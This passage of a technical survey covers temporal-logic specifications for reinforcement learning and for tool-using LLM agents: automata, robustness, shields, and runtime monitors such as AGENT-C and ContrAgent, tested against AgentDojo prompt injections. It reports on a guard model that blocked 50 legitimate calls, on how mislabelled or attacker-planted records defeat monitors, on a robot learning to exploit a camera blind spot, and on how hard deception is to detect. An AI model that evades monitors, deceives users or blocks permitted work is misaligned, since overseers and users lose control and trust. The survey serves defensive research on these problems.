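A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. At each step of a run, it takes the set of propositions that hold and moves to the next state. The automaton for G(not red) and (not blue U green) needs three states:

- *Waiting*: the robot has not yet reached green and has broken no rule. Open floor leaves the automaton in waiting, green moves it to cleared, and blue or red moves it to violated.
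- *Cleared*: the robot has been to green. Red moves the automaton to violated, and everything else leaves it in cleared.
- *Violated*: the robot has broken a rule. Nothing leads out of this state.

The automaton starts in the waiting state and processes the set for step 0 first, so a robot that starts on green is cleared immediately. On the run ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, the automaton's states after each step are waiting, cleared, cleared, cleared. On ∅, {blue}, {green}, ∅, it goes to violated at step 1 and stays there.

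A finite run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in the cleared state. For the weak until, the automaton is the same, but ending in the waiting state also counts as success. Infinite runs have no last state, so acceptance has to depend on which states recur. Kasenberg and Scheutz use deterministic Rabin automata, which exist for every LTL formula. Such an automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, (Fin, Inf). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often. The robot's formula needs a single pair, with violated in Fin and cleared in Inf.

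### The product of automaton and environment

To give the agent this memory, a designer runs the automaton alongside the MDP. Each state of the combined process, called the product, is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. If δ(q, σ) is the automaton's next state after it processes the set σ in state q, the transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

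The automaton adds no randomness, because its current state and the environment's next state determine its next state. Suppose the robot is at the edge of a blue zone, and driving forward takes it into blue with probability 0.9 and leaves it at the edge with probability 0.1. Driving forward then leads from (edge, waiting) to (blue, violated) with probability 0.9, and from (edge, cleared) to (blue, cleared) with the same probability. A stationary policy on the product can therefore turn away when the automaton is in "waiting" and drive forward when it is in "cleared", which a stationary policy on the original states could not do.

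The safety part of the formula is now "never enter violated", a condition on single states of the product. A budget on a one-off cost of 1 for entering violated limits the probability of breaking the safety part, just as it did for entering red, so the methods of constrained reinforcement learning apply directly. The strong until also requires a visit to green, so the designer has to assign the same cost if the agent is still in waiting when time runs out, and the state then has to include a clock.

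For infinite runs, the calculation uses end components. An end component is a set of product states, together with permitted actions, within which the agent can stay forever and keep returning to every state. It is accepting if it meets the Rabin condition. For the robot, a red-free stretch of floor that it can avoid leaving forms an accepting component when the automaton is in the cleared state. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting component. If the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can compute this probability.

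The product solves the memory problem, but its signals can be rare. The automaton changes state at most twice in any run, and a robot that wanders for 900 steps without finding green gets no signal of whether it came close.

### Robustness

Robustness replaces true and false with a margin. To compute it, the designer has to write the propositions as thresholds on measurements, as in STL. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, train a simulated agent under the robot's two requirements in this form, where d stands for the distance to the nearest zone of a colour:

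G(d_red > 0.2) and (d_blue > 0.25 U d_green < 0.08).

The rules below follow Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, who define robustness for finite runs of any length:

- d > c has robustness d − c, and d < c has robustness c − d.
- "Not φ" has minus the robustness of φ.
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two values, and "φ or ψ" the larger.
- G φ has the smallest value that φ takes at any step from now on.
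- F φ has the largest value that φ takes at any step from now on.
- For φ U ψ, consider each step j in turn. Take the value of ψ at j and the values of φ at all steps before j, and keep the smallest. The robustness is the largest of the numbers this gives over all j.

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Suppose the robot's distances to red over three steps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25. With a limit of 0.2, the margins are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, so G(d_red > 0.2) has robustness 0.05, the smallest margin. The robot could have been almost 0.05 closer to red at every step without breaking the rule. If the distances are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the margins are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, and the robustness is −0.1.

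For the until part, suppose the distances to blue are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, which give margins of 0.35, 0.15 and −0.15. Suppose the distances to green are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.3, which give margins of −0.42, 0.03 and −0.22.

- j = 0: there are no earlier steps, so the value is −0.42.
- j = 1: the smaller of 0.03 and 0.35 is 0.03.
- j = 2: the smallest of −0.22, 0.35 and 0.15 is −0.22.

The largest of these values is 0.03, so the run satisfies the until formula despite the robot's move towards blue at step 2. On the safe run past red, the whole conjunction has robustness 0.03, the smaller of 0.05 and 0.03. The robot's narrowest margin is at the green zone, which it only just reaches.

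Taking a minimum over distances makes sense because they share a unit. If one part of a formula is measured in metres and another in metres per second, the choice of units determines which part counts as the weakest. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) suggest mapping the values into a common range before adding them up.

### Robustness as a training signal

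*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used robustness in Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run value of each action in each state. Li and colleagues extended the idea to continuous states and actions, giving the robustness of the whole run as a single reward at the end. In one of their simulations, an arm with three joints had to reach a goal, stay there, and avoid two obstacles. They compared robustness with two handmade rewards, one that gave fixed amounts for reaching the goal or hitting an obstacle and one based on distances. The arm learned faster with robustness and ended with better policies, but Li and colleagues measured quality by robustness, which only their method was maximising.

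In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) compute the robustness of the run so far at every step and give the agent a reward equal to the change since the previous step. They use behaviour trees, which combine STL formulas into larger tasks, but the arithmetic is the same for a single formula. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final robustness minus the initial one, so maximising their sum maximises the final robustness.

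After a violation, this scheme does not reward the agent for returning to safety. On the run with distances to red of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the robustness so far is 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The robot loses 0.4 for approaching red and gains nothing for moving away, because no later step can raise the minimum. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty at every step on which the agent is breaking a safety rule, proportional to how badly it breaks it. Puranic and colleagues instead end the training episode as soon as the agent violates a hard requirement, which prevents further damage but gives the agent no practice in recovering.

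Taking the minimum also means that progress on any part except the lowest-valued one earns no reward. While the robot is far from green, the until part has the lowest value, so staying farther from red earns nothing. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner add a term that rewards progress on every part of a joint task.

A more serious problem is that the policy with the highest average robustness may not be the safest one. Suppose a cautious policy always achieves 0.05, and so never breaks the rule, while a bold one achieves 0.3 on half of its runs and −0.1 on the other half. The bold policy has the higher average, 0.1, although it breaks the rule half the time. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that the probability of satisfaction is at least the expected score divided by the highest achievable score. If 0.3 is the highest, this guarantees a probability of at least one third for the bold policy but only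 one sixth for the cautious one.

For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the probability of satisfaction rather than expected robustness. They note that robustness, like the plain verdict, depends on the run's history and so needs memory. Earlier methods either stored recent states, which becomes unmanageable when a formula spans a long time, or accepted only some STL formulas. Bozkurt and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton with a clock and derive the rewards from its acceptance condition. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, this method produced higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness than robustness rewards did.

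Minima and maxima also cause difficulty for software that plans a trajectory by following gradients, because these functions have kinks. Such software uses smooth approximations, and *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) points out that the approximation therefore determines which trajectories count as feasible. With some approximations, the weight on the violating steps can shrink towards zero as the run gets longer, so the planner does little to correct them.

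### Violation cost

Robustness records only the worst moment, so it cannot tell a brief lapse from a long one of the same depth. A yes-or-no verdict is coarser still. Kasenberg and Scheutz observe that, for G p, it treats a run on which p fails once like a run on which p never holds. Their alternative is the violation cost, the discounted number of time steps that would have to be skipped for the run to satisfy the formula. If N is a set of steps and τ \ N is the run τ with those steps removed, then

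Viol_φ(τ) = the minimum of Σ γᵗ over t in N, taken over all N for which τ \ N satisfies φ.

With γ = 0.9, a run where p fails only at step 2 has a violation cost of 0.9² = 0.81 under "always p", because skipping that step is enough to satisfy the formula. If p fails at step 0 and every later even step, the violation cost is 1/(1 − 0.81), about 5.3. A run that satisfies the formula has a violation cost of 0. For the robot, visiting blue at step 1 and green at step 2 has a violation cost of 0.9, because skipping the blue step leaves a run that satisfies its formula.

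The table compares the measures for G(d_red > 0.2). After the steps shown, the robot stays at a distance of 0.5.

| Distances to red | Verdict | Robustness | Violation cost (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.25 | true | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.19, 0.4 | false | −0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | false | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | false | −0.1 | 1.71 |

Robustness distinguishes the shallow lapse in the second row from the deep one in the third, and violation cost distinguishes the short lapse in the third row from the long one in the fourth. Robustness works better when sensors are noisy and the designer wants a margin, or when a learner needs a signal of whether it is getting closer to satisfying the formula. Violation cost suits rules that an agent will sometimes have to break, because every further step of violation increases the total. A robot that has strayed into red therefore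 has an incentive to leave, which it would not have under the plain formula G(not red). This tolerance for lapses also helps in inferring formulas from imperfect demonstrations.

However, violation cost cannot measure how badly a run fails when a required event never happens. If the robot idles forever, skipping steps cannot add a visit to green, so the cost of violating F green is not finite. Robustness can handle this case because it increases the closer the robot ever gets to green. Neither score can replace the probability of satisfaction if the designer needs to limit how often the formula fails.

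### When the formulas conflict

When no policy can satisfy all the formulas, the probability of satisfying their conjunction is zero for every policy, so maximising it gives the agent no guidance. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses violation cost to choose between the formulas. Each norm is an LTL formula with a weight w. At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides which norms to suspend. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and adds w, discounted by γ per elapsed step, to the violation cost. The agent plans on the product of the environment and all the automata to find the policy with the lowest expected violation cost.

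Their test case is a simulated robot that vacuums two rooms while a person moves about and makes messes. It has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't let people come to harm (40,000). The discount factor is 0.99. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran four scenarios:

- *Ordinary cleaning.* The robot cannot keep the rooms clean at every moment, because new messes keep appearing and its battery runs down. It suspends the cleaning norm from time to time to recharge, since a flat battery would mean suspending it for ever.
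- *A puddle.* Vacuuming the water would damage the robot at a cost of 200. The puddle evaporates in three steps, and waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. The robot waits.
- *Broken glass.* The person enters the room with probability 0.125 per step and would be injured. Ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it costs 200. The robot vacuums it and accepts the damage.
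- *Broken glass and a phone call.* The robot can now warn the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives. Interrupting costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor for ever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass.

The last of these sensible-looking choices depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995, leaving the glass for ever would cost 200, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced discounting to keep the costs finite, and they call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. Using the average cost per step has the opposite fault, because a temporary violation adds nothing to the average over an infinite run.

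The method also needs the weights and every transition probability in advance. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, the agent has 1,024 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" to consider for each ordinary action. The method does make trade-offs explicit, since anyone can read the weights and dispute them. The four scenarios, with two rooms and at most four norms, are too small to show whether the method would work for a robot in a real household.

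### What finite experience can guarantee

The planning calculations above assume known transition probabilities, but a learning agent has to estimate them from experience. The usual standard for such learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A PAC algorithm takes an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

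*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in every environment if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it is true. "Green within ten steps" is finitary, but F green and G(not red) are not, so the limit applies to safety properties as well as liveness properties.

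The argument uses two environments that look alike. In each, the robot faces two buttons on a wall. Pressing one opens a gate to green with probability p, and pressing the other opens a gate to red with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Once the robot has gone through a gate, it stays there. The robot doesn't know which button is which. The best policy is to always press the right button, which leads to green with probability 1, while always pressing the wrong one leads to red with probability 1.

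Until a gate opens during training, the robot can only guess. After N presses, the chance that no gate has opened is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong half the time in at least one of the two environments. To keep the failure probability below δ, the robot therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, that is about 160 presses if p is 0.01 and about 16,100 if p is 0.0001. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary by building a similar pair of environments for each one.

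Finitary formulas avoid this problem because a rare event is unlikely to occur within a bounded run. If runs end after 1,000 steps and p is 0.0001, a robot that keeps pressing the wrong button ends up in red on 9.5 per cent of its runs, and this figure falls towards zero as p does. So when p is too small for the robot to tell the buttons apart, its choice hardly affects the outcome. ZoneEnv's limit of 1,000 steps therefore makes the running example learnable in principle, though the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour beyond that limit.

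Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for LTL objectives. When they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in one experiment, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9 rose steeply. Under the theorem, learning may still succeed in a particular environment, but nobody can guarantee the result without knowing more about that environment.

### Ways around the limit

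Yang and colleagues list four ways to proceed. A designer can choose a finitary formula. An algorithm can report the error bound it has reached when time runs out, although that bound may be as high as 1, which is uninformative. If a relevant fact about the environment is known, such as its smallest non-zero transition probability, the algorithm can use it; in the button example, knowing p is enough to calculate the required number of presses. The designer can also replace LTL with a similar but less demanding objective.

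Many training methods take the last route, often without emphasising it. They turn the formula into an automaton with rewards and add parameters such as a discount factor, and the resulting policy is optimal for the formula only as these parameters approach a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats such objectives as proxies for the formula and notes that the limit cannot be reached. A guarantee for the proxy therefore need not hold for the formula. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds for a narrower class of objectives when the learner can sample transitions from any state. It leaves open the extension to all requirements that automata over infinite runs can express.

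Another response is to guarantee an optimal policy eventually, without a deadline. The product construction reduces LTL objectives to the task of reaching a target state, which Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) study in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples to bring both the error and the failure probability down to 1/2ᵏ under that assumption. The assumption eventually becomes true, and only finitely many stages fail because the failure probabilities have a finite sum. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every policy the algorithm produces from some stage on is optimal.

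This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the learner cannot determine when it has reached that stage. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On the benchmark that Palasamudram and colleagues show in detail, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had found a good policy long before it could certify one. Their worst-case formula for the gap between the best policy and the runner-up is even less help, since it guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻⁵⁸ for ten states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1.

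For safety properties, knowledge of the environment can reduce a question about infinite time to one about a fixed number of steps. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) relies on a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Once the system is inside, it stays safe forever, so the samples only have to show that it will probably get there safely within a fixed number of steps. For the robot, a walled area without red would be such a set. The guarantee of a shield, which blocks dangerous actions while the agent runs, also depends on a model of the environment.

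## Enforcing a temporal formula while the agent runs

Training can make violations of the formula rare, but a trained policy may still violate it. A program that runs alongside the agent can check every step and sometimes stop the agent before a violation.

### Monitoring an unfinished run

A monitor has access only to the steps taken so far, so its verdict has to allow for every way the run could continue. There are three possible verdicts:

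- *Satisfied*: every continuation makes the formula true.
- *Violated*: every continuation makes it false.
- *Undecided*: some continuations make it true and others make it false.

For finite runs, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits the undecided verdict in two, according to whether the formula would be true if the run stopped now. If the robot has only crossed open floor, "not blue U green" is currently false, but the robot can still make it true by reaching green.

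A monitor can reach its verdict by running the automaton for the formula, or by rewriting the formula after every step so that it states what the rest of the run has to satisfy. The robot's monitor starts with G(not red) and (not blue U green). It rewrites this formula as follows on a run that crosses open floor, green, blue and finally red.

| Latest step | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Verdict |
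|---|---|---|
| ∅ | G(not red) and (not blue U green) | undecided, currently false |
| {green} | G(not red) | undecided, currently true |
| {blue} | G(not red) | undecided, currently true |
| {red} | nothing can satisfy it | violated |

Xiao and colleagues use rewriting because the work per step doesn't grow with the length of the run. The method never reports a false violation, but it can report a real one late. For example, a robot might have the rules "after blue, go to green at some point" and "after red, never enter green". Once it has been to blue and then to red without visiting green in between, it cannot obey both. A program that only simplifies formulas may keep "F green and G(not green)" without detecting the contradiction.

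### Why a shield has to look ahead

The monitor in the table raises its alarm when the robot is already in red. A shield acts earlier, blocking or replacing any action that would leave the agent without a guaranteed way to avoid a violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought this technique from conventional control software to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

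One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at all times. The level must stay below 100. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, and a simple check looks only one second ahead:

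- At 94 litres, the level can rise to at most 96 in the next second, so the check allows the agent to open the valve.
- At 96 litres, the valve has to stay open, and the level can rise to at most 98. The check finds nothing wrong.
- At 98 litres, the valve has to stay open for one more second, and the level can reach 100. The agent must now either close the valve too early or risk an overflow.

The check detects the problem only when no acceptable action is left. A shield detects it earlier by working backwards. A level of 98 is already unsafe if the valve must stay open for one more second, so a level of 96 with two seconds left is also unsafe, and so is opening the valve at 94. The shield therefore keeps the valve shut whenever the level is above 93. A robot that needs several steps to brake has the same problem when approaching a red zone.

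Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game between the environment and the agent. In the tank example, the environment chooses what happens to the water, within the stated limits, and the agent chooses the valve setting. This game has 602 states. The shield allows exactly the actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation, whatever the environment does. The method covers only safety properties.

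A designer can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. If the shield replaces a choice during training, the designer can penalize the agent for the rejected action or give that action the reward its replacement earned. Neither option ensures that the final policy is safe without the shield, so it has to stay on after training.

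The shield needs a model of the environment, which can be coarse and needs no probabilities but must include everything that could happen. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so if a broken valve lets in 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer applies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that designers seldom know the relevant dynamics. Their shield uses a range of possible values for each transition probability, and the designer can estimate these ranges from samples. The shield enforces the required probability of satisfying the formula in the worst case within those ranges.

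### Agents that act through tool calls

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and other software executes the call. Each call is one step of the trace.

This makes some rules easier to enforce than they are for a robot. Driving forward leads into red only through the physics of the floor, so a shield has to predict the result. A rule about which tools the agent may call concerns the actions themselves, so blocking a forbidden call is certain to prevent the violation. "No access to a record before an identity check" has the same form as the weak version of the robot's blue requirement:

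not access W identity check.

But this formula is too weak for a shop with more than one customer, because an agent could check Anna's identity and then open Ben's record. A useful rule has to connect the data in different calls. For travel bookings, *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) enforces a rule that an agent must check the distance before it books a trip, and it tracks each route separately so that a check of Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

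### AGENT-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGENT-C, which has a specification language for such rules. The language's main predicates are Before, After, Seq (one call and later another), Forall and Exists. Each applies to tool calls and can include conditions on their arguments. A rule can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and look up facts in the tools' databases.

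In one of their examples, a customer wants to return a camera and gives an order number. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. AGENT-C translates the rule into first-order logic, and its core is:

for every step t at which the agent requests the details of an order o, there is a step t′ < t at which the agent looked up a user by email, and the lookup returned the owner of o.

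Suppose the model begins by requesting the order details. AGENT-C adds this call to the record of the run and passes the record and the rule to Z3, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Future steps are left open, so Z3 checks whether any continuation of the run could comply. It finds none, because there was no earlier lookup and no later step can supply one. AGENT-C discards the call before it is executed, returns to the point where the model began to write the tool's name, and makes the rejected choice less likely on the next attempt. If the model now looks up the customer by email, AGENT-C allows that call. It then allows the request for the order only if the order belongs to the customer the lookup returned.

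This procedure, constrained generation, requires the model's probabilities for each piece of text. Commercial providers usually don't share these, so for their models AGENT-C requests a complete new call instead. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error and executes none of the rejected calls. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has followed the rules so far, any call AGENT-C allows will keep it compliant.

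They tested AGENT-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline cases in τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks, and added 17 adversarial cases for each setting, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. They compared it with AgentSpec, which enforces handwritten rules; DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent follows a written policy; and agents with no guard. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy. Utility is the share that follow the policy and also complete the task. Harm is the share in which the agent breaks the policy and carries out the harmful request. The table gives the retail results in per cent.

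| Model | Guard | Conformance, ordinary | Utility, ordinary | Conformance, adversarial | Harm, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AGENT-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AGENT-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
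| GPT-5 | AGENT-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 3.9 |

On the airline tasks, AGENT-C again reached full conformance and no harm. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's utility only slightly, from 42.0 to 43.5 per cent. With Qwen3-32B, its utility was 35.8 per cent, below AgentSpec's 38.7 per cent, and ordinary tasks took 44 per cent longer than without a guard.

The 100 per cent conformance follows from the proof, so it mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The harm figures are more independent evidence, because Kamath and colleagues listed the malicious actions for each case by hand, but there are only 17 cases per setting. Part of the gain in utility comes from how utility is defined, because an agent that completes a task but breaks a rule on the way scores zero.

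### Contracts between agent and environment

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses contracts that each consist of two LTLf formulas: an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee may be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor attributes the failure to the environment rather than the agent.

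Suppose a guarantee requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42:

(not refund U approval) and G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

If the agent proposes a refund before the approval, the first part becomes permanently false, and the monitor rejects the call. If the agent has the approval but proposes a $50 refund, the second part fails, and the monitor again rejects the call. The monitor can also return a message that names the missing step, which matters because an agent that learns only that its call failed may keep trying. Anand and colleagues recorded a flight-booking run in which DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, citing a requirement that didn't apply to that task.

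Some duties, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, can be fulfilled at any time before a run ends. When the agent tries to finish, ContrAgent reminds it of any unfulfilled duties and counts those that remain as violations.

AGENT-C and ContrAgent can both require that actions happen in a certain sequence and that one action be followed by another. AGENT-C can also connect calls through shared data and look up facts, so "the order must belong to the identified customer" is easy to state. ContrAgent has a fixed list of tests on calls, results and stored values. It can require that the customer number in a call match a stored identity, but it can't query a database to see who owns an order. In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues left out every policy rule that depended on such facts.

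Unlike AGENT-C, ContrAgent has a "next" operator, so it can require a particular call as the agent's very next action. It also keeps running totals, for rules such as "at most two transfers", and checks whether its contracts conflict. Its duties can depend on the result of a later call, whereas AGENT-C can require a follow-up call but cannot require that the call succeed. Only the version of AGENT-C with constrained generation relies on control over the model's text generation, although Xiao and colleagues describe AGENT-C itself as reliant on it.

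ContrAgent was tested on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. The agent's model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
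| second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure only in the prompt blocked fewer forbidden tasks (45 per cent), while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. The share of permitted tasks completed with ContrAgent fell to 68 per cent, because stopping a weak agent from breaking rules doesn't make it more capable.

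Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email. For GPT-4o, ContrAgent would have cut the attackers' success rate from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, while the share of attack-free tasks completed would have fallen from 72.6 to 71.8 per cent. These figures are less reliable than the SOPBench ones because a replay can't show how an agent would react to a blocked call, and because the contracts used the benchmark's own information about which recipients were legitimate. The results also don't show whether ContrAgent works better than AGENT-C, which was not among the baselines and was tested on different tasks with different measures.

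### When the labels are wrong

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. If the robot's camera reports open floor where there is red, the shield permits the move.

In Anand and colleagues' system for shielding LLM agents, one language model turns the customer's request and the tools' replies into labels, and a conventional program applies the temporal rules to them. To measure how much the labels matter, they changed only the labelling model and recorded the share of tasks in which an agent succeeded on all three of three attempts. In one set of tasks, the share was 80 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and 2 per cent with several smaller models. Without a shield, the same agent passed a stricter test, succeeding on all five of five attempts, in 33 per cent of these tasks, so a shield with bad labels was worse than none. In a set of retail tasks, however, the choice of labeller made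 little difference.

A simpler labeller can classify tools by name. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used keywords to sort tools into classes such as "payment" and "deletion". On 54 names that they had labelled by hand, 90 per cent of the classes the method assigned were correct, and it found 84 per cent of the correct classes. They then replayed AgentDojo runs against general rules such as "no payment without earlier approval". The monitor raised an alarm on 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The main cause of these false alarms was missing information. AgentDojo lets the user send only one message, at the start, so the user cannot approve anything later and every payment looks unapproved.

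An attacker can also plant false information in the record. Kekatos and colleagues found that a rule allowing payments only to known recipients failed when an attacker could make a new recipient look like a known one. Accepting recipients only from lookups the agent had requested stopped the attacks they tested, but it would not help if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

Wrong labels are not always the main reason that unsafe runs go uncaught. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs, their contracts caught 75.1 per cent. Correcting the most influential label raised this only to 75.4 per cent, and they attribute the remaining gap to rules that the contracts didn't include.

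Harms that depend on meaning are harder to detect. R-Judge is a collection of 571 recorded agent runs, 301 of them unsafe. The general rules of Kekatos and colleagues caught 23.6 per cent of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe runs involved problems such as leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, which leave no pattern in the order of tool calls. Xiao and colleagues caught 87 per cent on the same collection, but they derived their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, so their result may not carry over to other harms. They too report that the runs they missed depended on meaning.

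Deception is an extreme example of a property that is easier to write in LTL than to detect. The formula G(not deceive) expresses "never deceive the user", but someone has to supply a test for "deceive". An agent that tells a customer "I found no cheaper flight" is deceiving them if it didn't look, or if it found one and concealed it, but the same message is honest if it searched and found none. Checking the search log may expose this lie, but no reliable test covers deception in general. A second language model could judge each message, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as that model's judgement.

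### The dispute over formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues for building AI systems around formal guarantees. Such a system has a world model, which describes how its actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines what is acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. A shield has all three on a small scale. The limits on the water flow are its world model, the temporal formula is its specification, and the program that solves the game is its verifier.

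The proposal has an answer to the objection about labels. Its guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than absolute. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than will really happen. It can therefore include detection errors. Suppose a robot's camera misses a red zone on at most one approach in 1,000, whatever the circumstances, and the robot approaches red zones at most 20 times per run. If the shield works perfectly whenever the camera does, the probability of entering a red zone during a run is at most 20 × 0.001, or 2 per cent.

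It is hard to find an error rate that holds for the agent in question. An average from ordinary driving is not enough, because training can change which situations arise. If there is a reward behind a red zone, the robot may learn to approach from the one angle at which the camera fails, and the average is then a poor guide to the risk. The designer needs an upper limit on the error rate at the worst angle, which is much harder to establish. For deception, researchers don't even have an agreed set of cases on which to measure an error rate.

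Verifying the agent itself is another obstacle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, considers it currently impractical to verify a whole system that contains a large language model. It recommends run-time checks to supplement such verification, not replace it. AGENT-C avoids the obstacle because its proof covers only the program that filters the calls, not the language model. This works for the identity check because the software that executes the calls also records them. To guarantee that the agent never misleads a customer, the world model would also have to describe what the customer will believe after reading each message.

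## Finding a formula that separates acceptable from unacceptable runs

The methods for training and run-time enforcement all start from a formula somebody has written. People who can't write temporal logic can often judge whether a recorded run was acceptable. Given enough of these judgements, a program can search for a formula that agrees with them.

### The learning problem

The learner receives a finite set of acceptable traces and a finite set of unacceptable ones, with no trace in both. A separating formula is true of every acceptable trace and false of every unacceptable one. The task is to find one with as few symbols as possible. In *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, Camacho and McIlraith (2019) count a negated proposition such as "not blue" as one symbol, so G(not red) has size 2 and "not blue U green" has size 3.

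Suppose someone has labelled four short runs of the robot:

- acceptable: ∅, {green}, {blue}
- acceptable: {green}, ∅, {blue}
- unacceptable: ∅, {blue}, {green}
- unacceptable: {blue}, {green}, ∅

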